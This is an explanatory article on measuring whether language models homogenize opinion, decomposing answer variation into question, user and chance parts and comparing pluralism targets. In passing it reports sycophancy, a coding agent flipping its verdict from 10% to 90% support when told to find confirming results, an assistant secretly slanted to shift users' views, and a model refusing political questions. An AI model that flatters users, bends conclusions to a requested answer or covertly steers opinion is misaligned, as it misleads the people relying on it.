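# Measuring opinion homogenization by language models: variation within questions and across users

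## What it means for a model to give everyone the same view

Opinion homogenization is a narrowing of the range of views that people hold or encounter on questions with no single correct answer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have made it a current concern because very many people now ask the same few systems such questions. If a model gives nearly all of them the same position, they encounter a narrow range of views, even if that position is sensible. Finding out whether this happens is difficult because a model's answers differ for several reasons at once, and some of those differences don't affect whether everyone gets the same view.

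Calling a range of opinion narrow or "homogeneous" also has a clear meaning only in comparison with a baseline, such as the spread of opinion in a national survey or in essays that people write without a model's help.

The concern applies to contested questions, such as whether voting should be compulsory, on which informed people disagree because of their values or judgement. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) presents a framework centred on how the role of variation in model output depends on the task. On factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, variation is error, while on questions of value its absence can erase the views of part of the population. On a contested question, the view matters, meaning the position an answer takes as distinct from its wording. Two answers can both favour compulsory voting and share hardly a sentence.

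### What can vary

Suppose several thousand people ask one model in the same week whether voting should be compulsory, and we pool its answers with its answers to everything else they asked. Any two answers in the pool can differ because the questions were different, because the users were different, or by chance.

The easiest differences to see are those between answers to different questions. An answer about voting and one about zoos differ in subject and vocabulary, and may reach opposite verdicts. These differences don't show whether two people who both asked about voting got the same view.

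Users differ in how much they reveal about themselves to a model. One person types only the question, another mentions being a trade unionist, and a third has months of earlier conversations in the product's memory. Any such hint about the user is a user cue, and when answers shift reliably from user to user, they show between-user variation. This variation may be a welcome adjustment to the user's circumstances, or it may be sycophancy, a shift towards whatever the user seems to believe or want to hear. Dhingra notes that in open-ended conversation people want answers to vary across users but stay consistent for any one user, and treats sycophancy as the result of adjusting too far.

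A language model writes partly by chance. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. One complete answer produced this way is a draw, and asking again with the same input gives another draw. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely tokens more often. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, chose a temperature of 0.85 for a writing assistant because they wanted varied suggestions.

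Raising the temperature need not bring out new views, though. If nearly all of a model's probability lies on answers in favour of compulsory voting, more randomness will mostly produce the same position in different words. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) ran two models at a temperature of 0.9, which they chose to favour variety. People's essays grew more alike when they wrote with InstructGPT, which had been through post-training, but not when they wrote with GPT-3, which had not. In post-training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and suits human preferences. Dhingra gives a common explanation, that this might narrow the output because it averages over people who want different things. *Where does output diversity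 collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks diversity through the successive stages of post-training, with separate scores for the variety of answers to each input.

How uniform a model appears can depend on whether one counts its methods or its conclusions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents (language models that write and run programs on their own) the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Earlier, 73 human research teams had analyzed those data and reached estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each agent did the task twenty times with no memory of its earlier runs. One of them, Claude Code, produced between 14 and 107 usable estimates per run, and across its runs it tried nearly three times as many statistical specifications as the other agent. Yet only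 10% of its runs ended with the verdict that the data supported the hypothesis, so its verdicts were close to uniform even though its methods varied widely.

Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the prompt. Giving the agents the prior beliefs of a researcher opposed to immigration changed their methods but not their verdicts. Explicitly telling Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis raised its support from 10% to 90%, with almost no change in the estimates themselves. That instruction is much blunter than the cues ordinary users give, and twenty runs on one question is a small sample. Still, the agent's consistent verdict under the neutral prompt did not predict its verdict under another prompt. Repeated draws from a single prompt cannot show how much answers depend on who is asking or how they ask.

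### Why a pooled score misleads

The simplest way to score a model's variety is to pool its answers to all questions and measure how mixed they are. But two models can get the same score and have very different effects on the range of opinion. Suppose one model answers yes to half of its contested questions and no to the other half, and gives every user the same answer to a given question. Another answers yes to half the people who ask any given question and no to the rest. Both pools are split evenly between yes and no, which is the highest possible score on yes-or-no questions. Yet only the first model gives everyone who asks about compulsory voting the same view.

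The problem gets worse with longer answers, because text about voting differs from text about zoos regardless of the opinions expressed. Adding questions on new subjects therefore tends to raise a pooled measure of textual variety even if the model does not change.

The remedy is to compare answers only with other answers to the same question. This measures variation within questions and excludes variety that exists only because the questions differ. Padmakumar and He took this approach, scoring each essay in their study by its average similarity to the others on the same topic and then averaging the scores over topics and writers.

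Variation within a question can come from randomness that affects all users alike or from the model treating users differently. Suppose most people who ask a yes-or-no question about voting get a yes and the rest get a no. Everyone might have the same chance of getting a yes, so a person who got a yes on Monday could well get a no on Tuesday. Or the model might always give city dwellers a yes and country people a no. If researchers collect one answer from each user, both cases produce the same tally. Researchers can tell them apart only by asking again on behalf of the same user and checking whether the answer changes. If the answers are random, someone who asks twice has a fair chance of seeing both views. If the model sorts its users, the population as a whole still receives both views, but each person only ever sees one.

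### Three things called homogenization

Writers on the subject use "homogenization" for at least three findings, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

A model may express the same view each time it answers a question, whoever is asking. To show this, researchers need to sample many answers to the same question, both from identical inputs and from inputs with different cues about the user, and assess the views separately from the wording. They also need a human comparison group, because if nine in ten people agree on a question, a model shouldn't be faulted for giving answers that mostly agree.

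Different models may agree with each other. Dhingra separates this agreement from self-repetition, following Jiang and colleagues' work on what they call an "Artificial Hivemind". Measuring it requires asking several models the same questions and sampling each model several times, since otherwise chance variation will be mistaken for a difference between models. Neither agreement nor self-repetition implies the other. Five models could each give the same view on compulsory voting every time and still differ from one another, so that anyone who switched products would get a different view. Five models could also each answer yes and no in the same proportions, and so agree closely without any of them being repetitive.

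People may become more alike after using models, but model output alone can't show this, because people ignore suggestions, argue with them and rewrite them. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, about one participant in four accepted none of the writing assistant's suggestions. Testing for convergence requires comparing people who used the model with people who did not, preferably assigned at random, and measuring how far apart the members of each group are on the same question. A study also needs to measure what people write separately from what they believe, because a person can keep a suggested sentence without adopting the opinion in it.

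### Why the number of users matters

A model that takes the same line on voting with everyone could narrow public opinion if it has a large share of the readers, whereas a newspaper columnist who repeats one line every week has little such effect because readers have other columnists. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported Alphabet's announcement that its Gemini app had passed a billion users. The two groups surely overlap, and most of what people ask is presumably not contested, so these totals indicate how widely a uniform answer could spread, not how many minds it has changed.

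Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that reach is only part of why language models homogenize thought. Schools, books and search engines also spread uniform ideas, but people adapted those ideas to their own purposes as they absorbed and applied them, whereas a language model supplies a finished argument. They also expect a feedback loop, in which model-written text shapes how people write and then becomes training data for later models. The paper is an opinion article, and the feedback loop is the more speculative of its two claims. They grant that some standardization helps people coordinate and understand each other.

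### Where the concern came from

The concern predates chatbots. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. They showed that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't unexpectedly fail. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms an identical list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the best candidate left on its list. When both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the runner-up from a list whose mistakes have already affected the first hire, whereas its own recruiter would have ranked the candidates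 independently.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this loss of independence can outweigh the gain in accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the next one on that list. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must make better hires, on average, when the rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other does, even though the two firms would make better hires if neither adopted it.

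With opinions, as in the theorem, each user may be right to consult the best model available, and their choices can still add up to a collective loss. The theorem does not apply directly, however, because the theorem's candidates have true values, while a contested question has no true answer.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the idea from identical systems to similar ones, such as systems built from the same training data. They named the resulting risk outcome homogenization, where every decision-maker rejects the same person. They measured it by dividing the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected from their individual error rates if the errors were unrelated. This adjustment keeps inaccurate systems from looking homogeneous merely because they fail often. Sharing training data reliably raised the measure,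 while sharing a foundation model (one large model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects that depended on the adaptation method. Shared training data or a shared foundation model is therefore a reason to suspect uniform output, but the output still needs to be measured.

In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 participants to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone, while the others used a language-model assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and in a survey afterwards 45% of them said it was, against 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved people the other way. This is good evidence that a model's slant can influence its users' stated opinions, and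 most of them did not notice the slant. It is not evidence of convergence, because a group's average can shift without its members moving closer together, and because the researchers made the assistants one-sided on purpose.

Padmakumar and He tested convergence directly, borrowing the term "monoculture" from Kleinberg and Raghavan. They hired 38 writers and collected 100 essays on ten topics in each of three conditions: writing alone, with GPT-3, and with InstructGPT. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the main points of essays on the same topic was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3, and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays differed significantly from the solo essays, and the difference was small. The score measures word overlap between summaries of the essays' main points, so it reflects content better than a comparison of the raw text would,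 but it doesn't directly record which side each writer took. The sentences people wrote themselves were no less diverse than those in the solo essays. The added similarity came from text that InstructGPT supplied, so it is uncertain whether the writers' opinions changed at all.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put questions from US public opinion surveys to language models and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The study found a mismatch that persisted even when the researchers steered a model towards a particular group. Some groups, including people over 65 and the widowed, were represented especially poorly. The method gave later researchers human answers to compare with a model's on each question. However, whose opinions a model resembles is a separate property from how widely its answers vary. Two models could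 both be far from the views of older Americans, even if one gave every user the same answer and the other gave widely varying answers.

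## Deciding how much variation a model should show

If a thousand people ask a model whether voting should be compulsory and all get the same answer, some will call that a failure to represent the public, and others will call it equal treatment. Measurement cannot settle this disagreement, because someone must first decide how much the answers should vary. Researchers and developers have proposed conflicting targets.

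### Three definitions of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can reflect people's differing values, and many researchers have since adopted these definitions. An invented question from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), about whether a city should expand car-free streets, helps distinguish them. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

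Distributional pluralism requires a model to be as likely to give each answer to a prompt as a chosen group of people is. Read literally, this calls for repeat variation, because it concerns the probabilities of different answers to one fixed prompt. Someone who asked about the streets twice would get different views 62% of the time. But a model that sorted its users could produce the same overall split without repeat variation. Across a population of users, the target therefore sets how much views should vary within a question, but not whether that variation comes from repeat variation or from differences between users.

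The target also depends on whose views the model is supposed to match, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who that should be for a general product such as ChatGPT. A good overall match to the chosen population can still hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one with 80% in favour of an option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two figures still produces the correct overall split of 50–50 and the correct amount of variation between the groups, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

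Under Overton pluralism, a model's response should cover all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. On the streets question, the model would describe the same three positions to everyone. The wording could change, but the views covered should hardly vary between users or between draws.

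A model that gives everybody the same balanced answer can therefore satisfy Overton pluralism completely and still fail distributional pluralism. Half the residents want a broad expansion, but the model never favours one. It always surveys the three positions, and few residents would offer such a survey as their own view. The model would still fail if each survey counted as a third of a vote for each position, because the residents don't divide into thirds. Conversely, a model that matches the 50–30–20 split with one-sided answers fails Overton pluralism, because each answer presents only one position. Before calling uniform answers homogenized, a researcher needs to know whether each answer presents one view or several.

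Steerable pluralism means taking on a given perspective when asked. If a user asks for the argument that gives priority to people with limited mobility, the model should make that argument faithfully. Answers should differ between users who request different perspectives and stay consistent when someone repeats a request, unless people who share the perspective disagree among themselves. A model with one fixed default can still be fully steerable, because the definition doesn't cover what the model does when nobody specifies a perspective. The definition also doesn't require the model to guess a user's politics from their vocabulary and adjust its view to match, which would be closer to sycophancy.

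A change in the answer isn't enough to show that steering works. Sourati and colleagues cite a case in which researchers prompted a model to answer as a person with impaired vision. Its answer to a question about immigration began with a remark about possibly not being able to see the US–Mexican border. That answer differs from the default, but it caricatures the people it is supposed to represent.

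### The case for one even-handed answer

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to handle political questions even-handedly, though they describe the goal differently. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), a model's objectivity should not change with the slant of the prompt. The model may mirror a user's tone, but its reasoning, its facts and its coverage of viewpoints should stay neutral. To test this, OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model then graded the answers for five faults:

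- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several are legitimate;
- refusing to engage without a valid reason.

OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on the charged ones.

This neutrality is a default that users can override. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which summarizes the company's rules for model behaviour, says models must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda, but users have broad freedom to customize what the model does. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for deferring to users. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In the terms used above, OpenAI wants the same balanced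 coverage for everyone by default and steerable pluralism on request.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says its Claude models should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour, so that people can reach their own conclusions. Anthropic trains the models to do this and repeats the instruction in the system prompt for every conversation in its app. It tests them with prompts that express views from across the political spectrum, and a model scores poorly if it defends one position at length but gives the opposing one a single sentence. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. By October, Anthropic was reporting 99% for its Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news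 site.

These even-handedness scores measure symmetry between political sides. A model could score highly by giving every user the same balanced overview or by writing equally strong one-sided essays for whoever asks for them. Its answers would hardly vary between users in the first case but would vary a great deal in the second. A high score is therefore poor evidence of whether a model homogenizes opinion.

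There are reasons besides company policy for a model to give every user the same answer. A model that adjusts its view to each user tells people what they already think, so they learn little from asking. It can also give political opponents different accounts of the facts. A conservative and a liberal who read the same facts and arguments about border policy may still disagree, but they will at least be working from the same information.

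A shared answer also has to be fair. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a test called "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side of a debate should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on each side. An answer that 60% of each side calls fair meets the equality condition, while one that 80% of one side and 40% of the other call fair does not. The test's advantage is that people who hold the views judge the answer, so the developer doesn't have to decide where the neutral centre is. Someone still has to decide which sides to count, which is harder on a question with five positions than on one with two.

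Advocates of variety reply that the developer still influences which views a balanced answer treats as reasonable, which come first and how persuasive each one sounds. If the shared answer omits a minority view, no reader sees it there. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral, though they think it is fairer than picking one answer. Even a fair survey of views may draw readers towards the middle if they all read the same one.

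### The case for variety

Part of the case for variation is that it represents people who disagree. Sorensen and colleagues object that when post-training averages over people's preferences, it treats their disagreement as noise. On the streets question, a model that always gave the most popular answer would leave out half the residents. However, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a 2025 dissertation from the University of Washington, reports that models before post-training match human distributions better but follow instructions poorly. It proposes a training method meant to improve both.

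Sourati and colleagues base their argument on collective intelligence. They cite research in which groups of people who reason in different ways outperformed groups of the most able individuals. They also cite the "wisdom of crowds", where people's separate estimates combine into a good one because their errors differ. When researchers gave language models tasks of this kind, the models converged on uniform, idealized responses, without the variety that makes a crowd useful.

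This argument is strongest for problems that have better and worse solutions. A contested question has no true value for the errors to cancel around, so the benefit must come from people raising considerations that others have missed. On this point, Sourati and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, who thought that a person could approach full knowledge of a subject only by hearing from "persons of every variety of opinion". But Mill was describing what each individual should hear, and a single answer covering many views provides this better than a model that gives each person one view at random. His argument supports distributional pluralism only if people who get different answers go on to talk to each other.

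Another risk is that one company's choices spread to everyone who uses its product. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that developers build their own values into models, often implicitly, while most users have little influence over the design. Sourati and colleagues add that a few powerful companies control the leading platforms and could use them to engineer public opinion. Their example is the Chinese model Qwen, which has refused to answer politically sensitive questions.

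Competition between developers may not give each user more varied answers. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report on a test covering nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections. Researchers at Convovo, a design studio, told two models to name one candidate in each race and not to hedge. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. Both models usually favored the same party even where most voters favored the other. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. The two models' pooled recommendations split almost evenly between the parties, but a person who used only one model would nearly always get a recommendation for the same party.

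OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. People also seldom ask so bluntly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week and finds that about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. Political use in general is much more common. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations in the Claude app on Election Day touched on politics. People mostly wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the contest was a judicial race or a ballot measure. Voters often have little else to go on in such contests, so a model's default could matter more than in a well-known race.

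Defenders of the even-handed answer can accept much of this and still reject varied answers as the solution. A model that picks its view at random, in proportion to the polls, gives some people the weaker argument by chance. It also repeats harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, a drawback that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. A model that instead matches its views to users risks confirming whatever each group already believes. These defenders think variety should come from people disagreeing with each other, and that the model should give everyone the same good material to argue from. This is reasonable if the material covers the range of views, so a study of homogenization has to check coverage as well as verdicts.

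### When agreement is a gain

Both arguments are weaker when evidence settles the question. If 30% of a population holds a false belief about a vaccine, a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat it to 30% of the people who ask. Giving everyone the correct answer reduces variation and leaves them better informed. Presenting the false belief and the truth as equals would create false balance. To avoid that, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, although they note that models in 2024 struggled to do this. More agreement can also be good on a contested question if people disagreed partly because some had the facts wrong.

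Separating settled questions from contested ones takes some care. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if people can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority, across various backgrounds, would agree with it. Like their definition of a reasonable answer, this mixes evidence with popularity. A false belief could therefore count as reasonable because many people share it, even after evidence has refuted it.

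It is safer to look at the evidence before the polls and to separate the factual and value parts of mixed questions. Whether earlier car-free schemes reduced injuries is a factual question that research may settle, whatever the polls show. How much inconvenience to accept for a given reduction in injuries is a question of values, and polls help show whether people disagree and along what lines. Some factual questions stay contested because the evidence is thin and informed people judge it differently. Researchers can report results both with and without borderline questions.

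Each target implies its own pattern of success and failure:

| Target | Desired pattern | Failing pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional pluralism | Views on each question appear in the same shares as in the chosen population | One view or one balanced survey every time; correct overall shares with groups' views swapped |
| Overton pluralism | Every answer covers all reasonable views, for all users and on every draw | One-sided answers, even if the side varies |
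| Steerable pluralism | Views differ with the perspective requested and stay steady when the request is repeated | The same view whatever the request; a caricature of the perspective |
| Even-handed default | The same facts and coverage whatever the user's slant | Views that follow user cues; more depth for one side |
| Accuracy on settled questions | The same correct answer for everyone | Answers that differ in substance; false balance |

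## Splitting the variation into its parts

Each target in the table requires a different mix of variation, so to test a model against one, researchers must measure how much of the variation in the model's answers comes from questions, from users and from chance. Two standard identities, one for entropy and one for variance, give the exact split if the probabilities are known. In practice researchers have only a few draws per user, so chance differences can look like differences between users.

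### Entropy

Let Q be a question picked at random from a fixed set, U a user picked at random, and Y the view in one answer, sorted into categories such as yes and no. Every user asks the model every question, so the mix of users is the same for each question.

Entropy, written H, measures how hard it is to predict which category an answer will fall into. If view i has probability pᵢ, then

H(Y) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

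and the result is in bits. A model that always gives the same view has an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally common views give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a 90–10 split between two views gives 0.47 bits.

The pooled entropy H(Y) ignores which question each answer belongs to. To get the within-question entropy, H(Y|Q), calculate the entropy separately for each question and average the results. The gap between the two is the mutual information I(Q;Y), which is the amount by which knowing the question makes the answer easier to predict:

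H(Y) = I(Q;Y) + H(Y|Q)

The first term on the right is between-question variation and the second is within-question variation. The same step works again inside each question. Calculate the entropy of the answers that one user gets to one question, and average over users and questions to get H(Y|Q,U). What is left of the within-question entropy is the part that knowing the user would remove:

H(Y|Q) = I(U;Y|Q) + H(Y|Q,U)

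Here the first term is between-user variation and the second is repeat variation. Putting the two lines together gives the full split:

H(Y) = I(Q;Y) + I(U;Y|Q) + H(Y|Q,U)

None of the three terms can be negative, and they always add up to the pooled entropy.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, used the first identity to show that entropy can stay high while a model's output stops depending on its input. They studied reasoning rather than opinions, training language models by trial and error on puzzles, mathematics and web tasks and recording the reasoning the models wrote before acting. The reasoning stayed varied for any one input but came to look much the same across inputs, which they called "template collapse". Across their training runs, an estimate of the mutual information between input and reasoning correlated positively with task success (+0.39), while entropy correlated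 weakly and negatively with it (−0.11 to −0.14).

Applying the identity to opinions extends *RAGEN-2*, but the failure to look for is the reverse of the one in that paper. A homogenizing model's answers still depend on the question, which keeps the pooled entropy high, but they no longer vary much within each question. *RAGEN-2* also counts everything the model is given as the input, so separating the question from the person asking requires the second identity as well as the first.

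### Three models with the same pooled score

Suppose three hypothetical models answer ten yes-or-no questions. Model A gives everyone the same fixed answers, yes to five questions and no to the other five. Model B picks yes or no at random every time, with equal probability. Model C answers yes to half the users and no to the other half, and never changes its answer when the same user asks again.

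| Model | Pooled entropy | Between questions | Within questions | Of which between users | Of which repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed answers | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: coin toss | 1 bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: sorts users | 1 bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pooled score is the same for all three models. The within-question score separates Model A from the other two but doesn't separate B from C. Separating those two requires repeated draws for the same user.

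Real models usually show a mix of both parts. Suppose that on some question a model answers yes 80% of the time to one group of users and 20% of the time to another group of equal size. Overall the answers split evenly, so the within-question entropy is 1 bit. Within each group, an 80–20 split has an entropy of 0.722 bits, which is the repeat part. The remaining 0.278 bits are the between-user part. Most of the entropy therefore comes from chance, even though the model answers the two groups very differently.

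The closest published match to this three-part split is *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025), which divides the variation in a model's answers into a part due to what the user wants to know, a part due to how the user phrases it, and a remainder. The researchers used 24 estimation tasks in areas such as travel and personal finance. Each task had 12 versions that called for different answers, with 10 paraphrases, and five Llama and Gemma models gave 25 answers to each prompt. What the user wanted to know accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models and about 50% in the larger ones.

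Kunievsky and Evans treat a large first share as a sign that the model understands the request, which is reasonable for estimates. Model A would get a perfect score on their index because all its variation comes from the questions. On contested questions, the same pattern is the most homogenized possible. Their calculation can still be used there, but without the assumption that the first share should be large.

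Their phrasing term is also relevant to opinions. If each user words the question in their own way, the between-user part includes differences due to wording. To isolate differences between the users themselves, researchers need to hold the wording fixed or give it a separate term.

### The same split in variance

Variance suits answers on a numerical scale, and it is easier to correct for small samples. Code yes as 1 and no as 0. Writing E for an average, the law of total variance, applied twice, gives

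Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|Q]) + E[Var(E[Y|Q,U] | Q)] + E[Var(Y|Q,U)]

The first term measures how much E[Y|Q], the share of yes answers to a question, varies from question to question. The second measures how much E[Y|Q,U], one user's probability of getting a yes, varies across users who ask the same question. The third is the variance that remains when one user asks one question repeatedly.

In the two groups, the users' probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 away from the mean of 0.5, so the between-user variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The repeat variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the total is 0.25.

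For yes-or-no answers, doubling these figures gives the chance that two answers disagree. Two people picked at random get different views 50% of the time (2 × 0.25), while one person who asks twice gets different views 32% of the time (2 × 0.16). This is probably the easiest way to report the result to people who don't work with entropy.

Between-user differences make up 36% of the variance in this example but only 28% of the entropy. Both figures are correct; they differ because variance and entropy weight lopsided splits differently. Shares from studies that used different scales are therefore not directly comparable.

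The choice between variance and entropy matters more with several answer options. Entropy ignores how far apart the options are. On a five-point scale from strong disagreement (1) to strong agreement (5), a model that splits its answers evenly between 4 and 5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one that splits them evenly between 1 and 5, but their variances are 0.25 and 4. Variance can only be computed from numbers, and numbering unordered options such as "tax", "ban" and "subsidize" would be arbitrary, so Kunievsky and Evans switch to the entropy version for categories.

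### When chance looks like a difference between users

Researchers estimate each user's probability of getting a yes from a few draws because they can't observe it directly. If they treat the estimates as exact, they overestimate the between-user part of the variation.

Model B shows why a naive estimate of the between-user variance is too high. Every user has a 50% chance of a yes on each draw. If the model is asked five times on behalf of each user, some users will get four yeses and others one, although the model treats them all alike. The share of yeses in n draws has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which here is 0.25/5 = 0.05. The naive estimate will therefore average 0.05, a fifth of the total variance, when the true value is zero.

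In the two-group example, the naive estimate averages 0.09 + 0.16/5 = 0.122 instead of 0.09. The repeat part is too small by the same amount, at 0.128 instead of 0.16. The two still add up to 0.25, so checking the total won't reveal the mistake. Recruiting more users won't fix it, because the estimate converges to 0.122. With a single draw per user, the naive method assigns all of the within-question variance to users.

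The correction is to estimate the noise and subtract it. For one question and n draws per user:

1. Calculate each user's observed share of yes answers, p̂, and the variance of these shares across users, s² (dividing by the number of users minus one).
2. Estimate the noise in each share as p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), and average this over users.
3. Subtract the average noise from s² to get the between-user variance.
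4. Multiply the average noise by n to get the repeat variance.

In the two-group example with five draws, p̂(1 − p̂) averages 0.128. Dividing by 4 gives 0.032, and subtracting that from 0.122 gives 0.09, the correct value. For Model B, the same calculation gives 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. This is the standard estimator from analysis of variance (ANOVA), a family of methods for comparing variation within and between groups. Kunievsky and Evans used ANOVA to deal with finite samples even though they had 25 answers per prompt.

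A corrected estimate can fall slightly below zero when users hardly differ. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which fits a related model to decisions about complaints from people with different identities, sets negative estimates to zero before calculating shares. This is harmless for a single overall figure, but doing it for each question and then averaging biases the average upward, because it raises the negative estimates and leaves the overestimates unchanged.

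Entropy has the same problem but no solution as clean. With five draws per user, the naive between-user entropy averages about 0.17 bits for Model B, where the true value is 0, and 0.45 bits for the two groups, where the true value is 0.278. A useful check is to shuffle the answers among users within each question and recalculate the between-user entropy. Shuffling breaks any link between users and answers, so any entropy that remains between users is due to chance.

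If the real figure is well above the shuffled ones, the answers depend on the user. Subtracting the shuffled figure gives a rougher estimate of how much. For the two groups, it gives 0.28 bits, which is almost exactly right. For Model C, whose answers contain no chance variation, it would reduce a true value of 1 bit to about 0.83. When the size of the user effect matters, it is safer to collect more draws per user or report the corrected variance.

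### Counting views

Ecologists have worked on the same division for decades. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, gives the example of researchers recording tree species in several forest plots. Gamma diversity is the diversity of all the plots pooled, alpha diversity is the average diversity within a plot, and beta diversity is the difference between plots. Alpha is as high as gamma if every plot has the same mix of trees, but if each plot has its own species, alpha is much lower and beta is high.

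For a model's answers, questions take the place of plots and views take the place of species. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, traces the three terms to the ecologist Robert Whittaker in 1960 and defines them through entropy. With entropy in bits, the definitions become:

- gamma = 2 to the power H(Y)
- alpha = 2 to the power H(Y|Q)
- beta = 2 to the power I(Q;Y)

Because the entropies add, the diversities multiply, and alpha × beta = gamma.

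Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives the effective number of views, which is the number of equally common views that would be just as diverse. In Leinster's example, there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so there is effectively one species. A model that splits its answers 90–10 between two views has 1.38 effective views, while a simple count would give two.

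Model A has a gamma of 2, an alpha of 1 and a beta of 2, meaning it gives two views overall but only one per question. Models B and C both have an alpha of 2 and a beta of 1, but splitting alpha by user distinguishes them. Each user meets two views in Model B, where there is effectively one kind of user, and one view in Model C, where there are effectively two kinds. The 80–20 groups fall in between, with 1.65 views per user and 1.21 kinds of user, which multiply to 2.

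Leinster proves two properties that matter for this use. First, splitting a community into two parts with the same mix of species changes neither alpha nor beta. Researchers therefore can't raise the true between-user part by dividing users into finer groups that get the same mix of answers, although they can raise the naive estimate that way because each group has fewer draws. Second, alpha and beta are independent, so the value of one doesn't limit the value of the other. But this proof applies when the number of species isn't fixed. On yes-or-no questions gamma can't exceed 2, so beta must be 1 when alpha is 2, and a low beta may only reflect the shortage of answer options.

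Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, applied the same multiplication to systems that generate text or images from prompts, with the similarity of embeddings (numerical representations of content) instead of fixed categories. In one comparison, they used two sets of images from the image generator DALL·E 3. The first set showed many breeds of dog and bird, generated from similar prompts. The second showed much the same dog and bird in many different scenes, generated from varied prompts. The second set had a higher pooled diversity score, but the first scored higher once the researchers took the prompts into account.

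An effective number can still mislead when reported alone. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and recorded what each of the 750 answers compared time to. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 of the answers offered several metaphors, and among the 617 that committed to one, the effective number was only 1.86.

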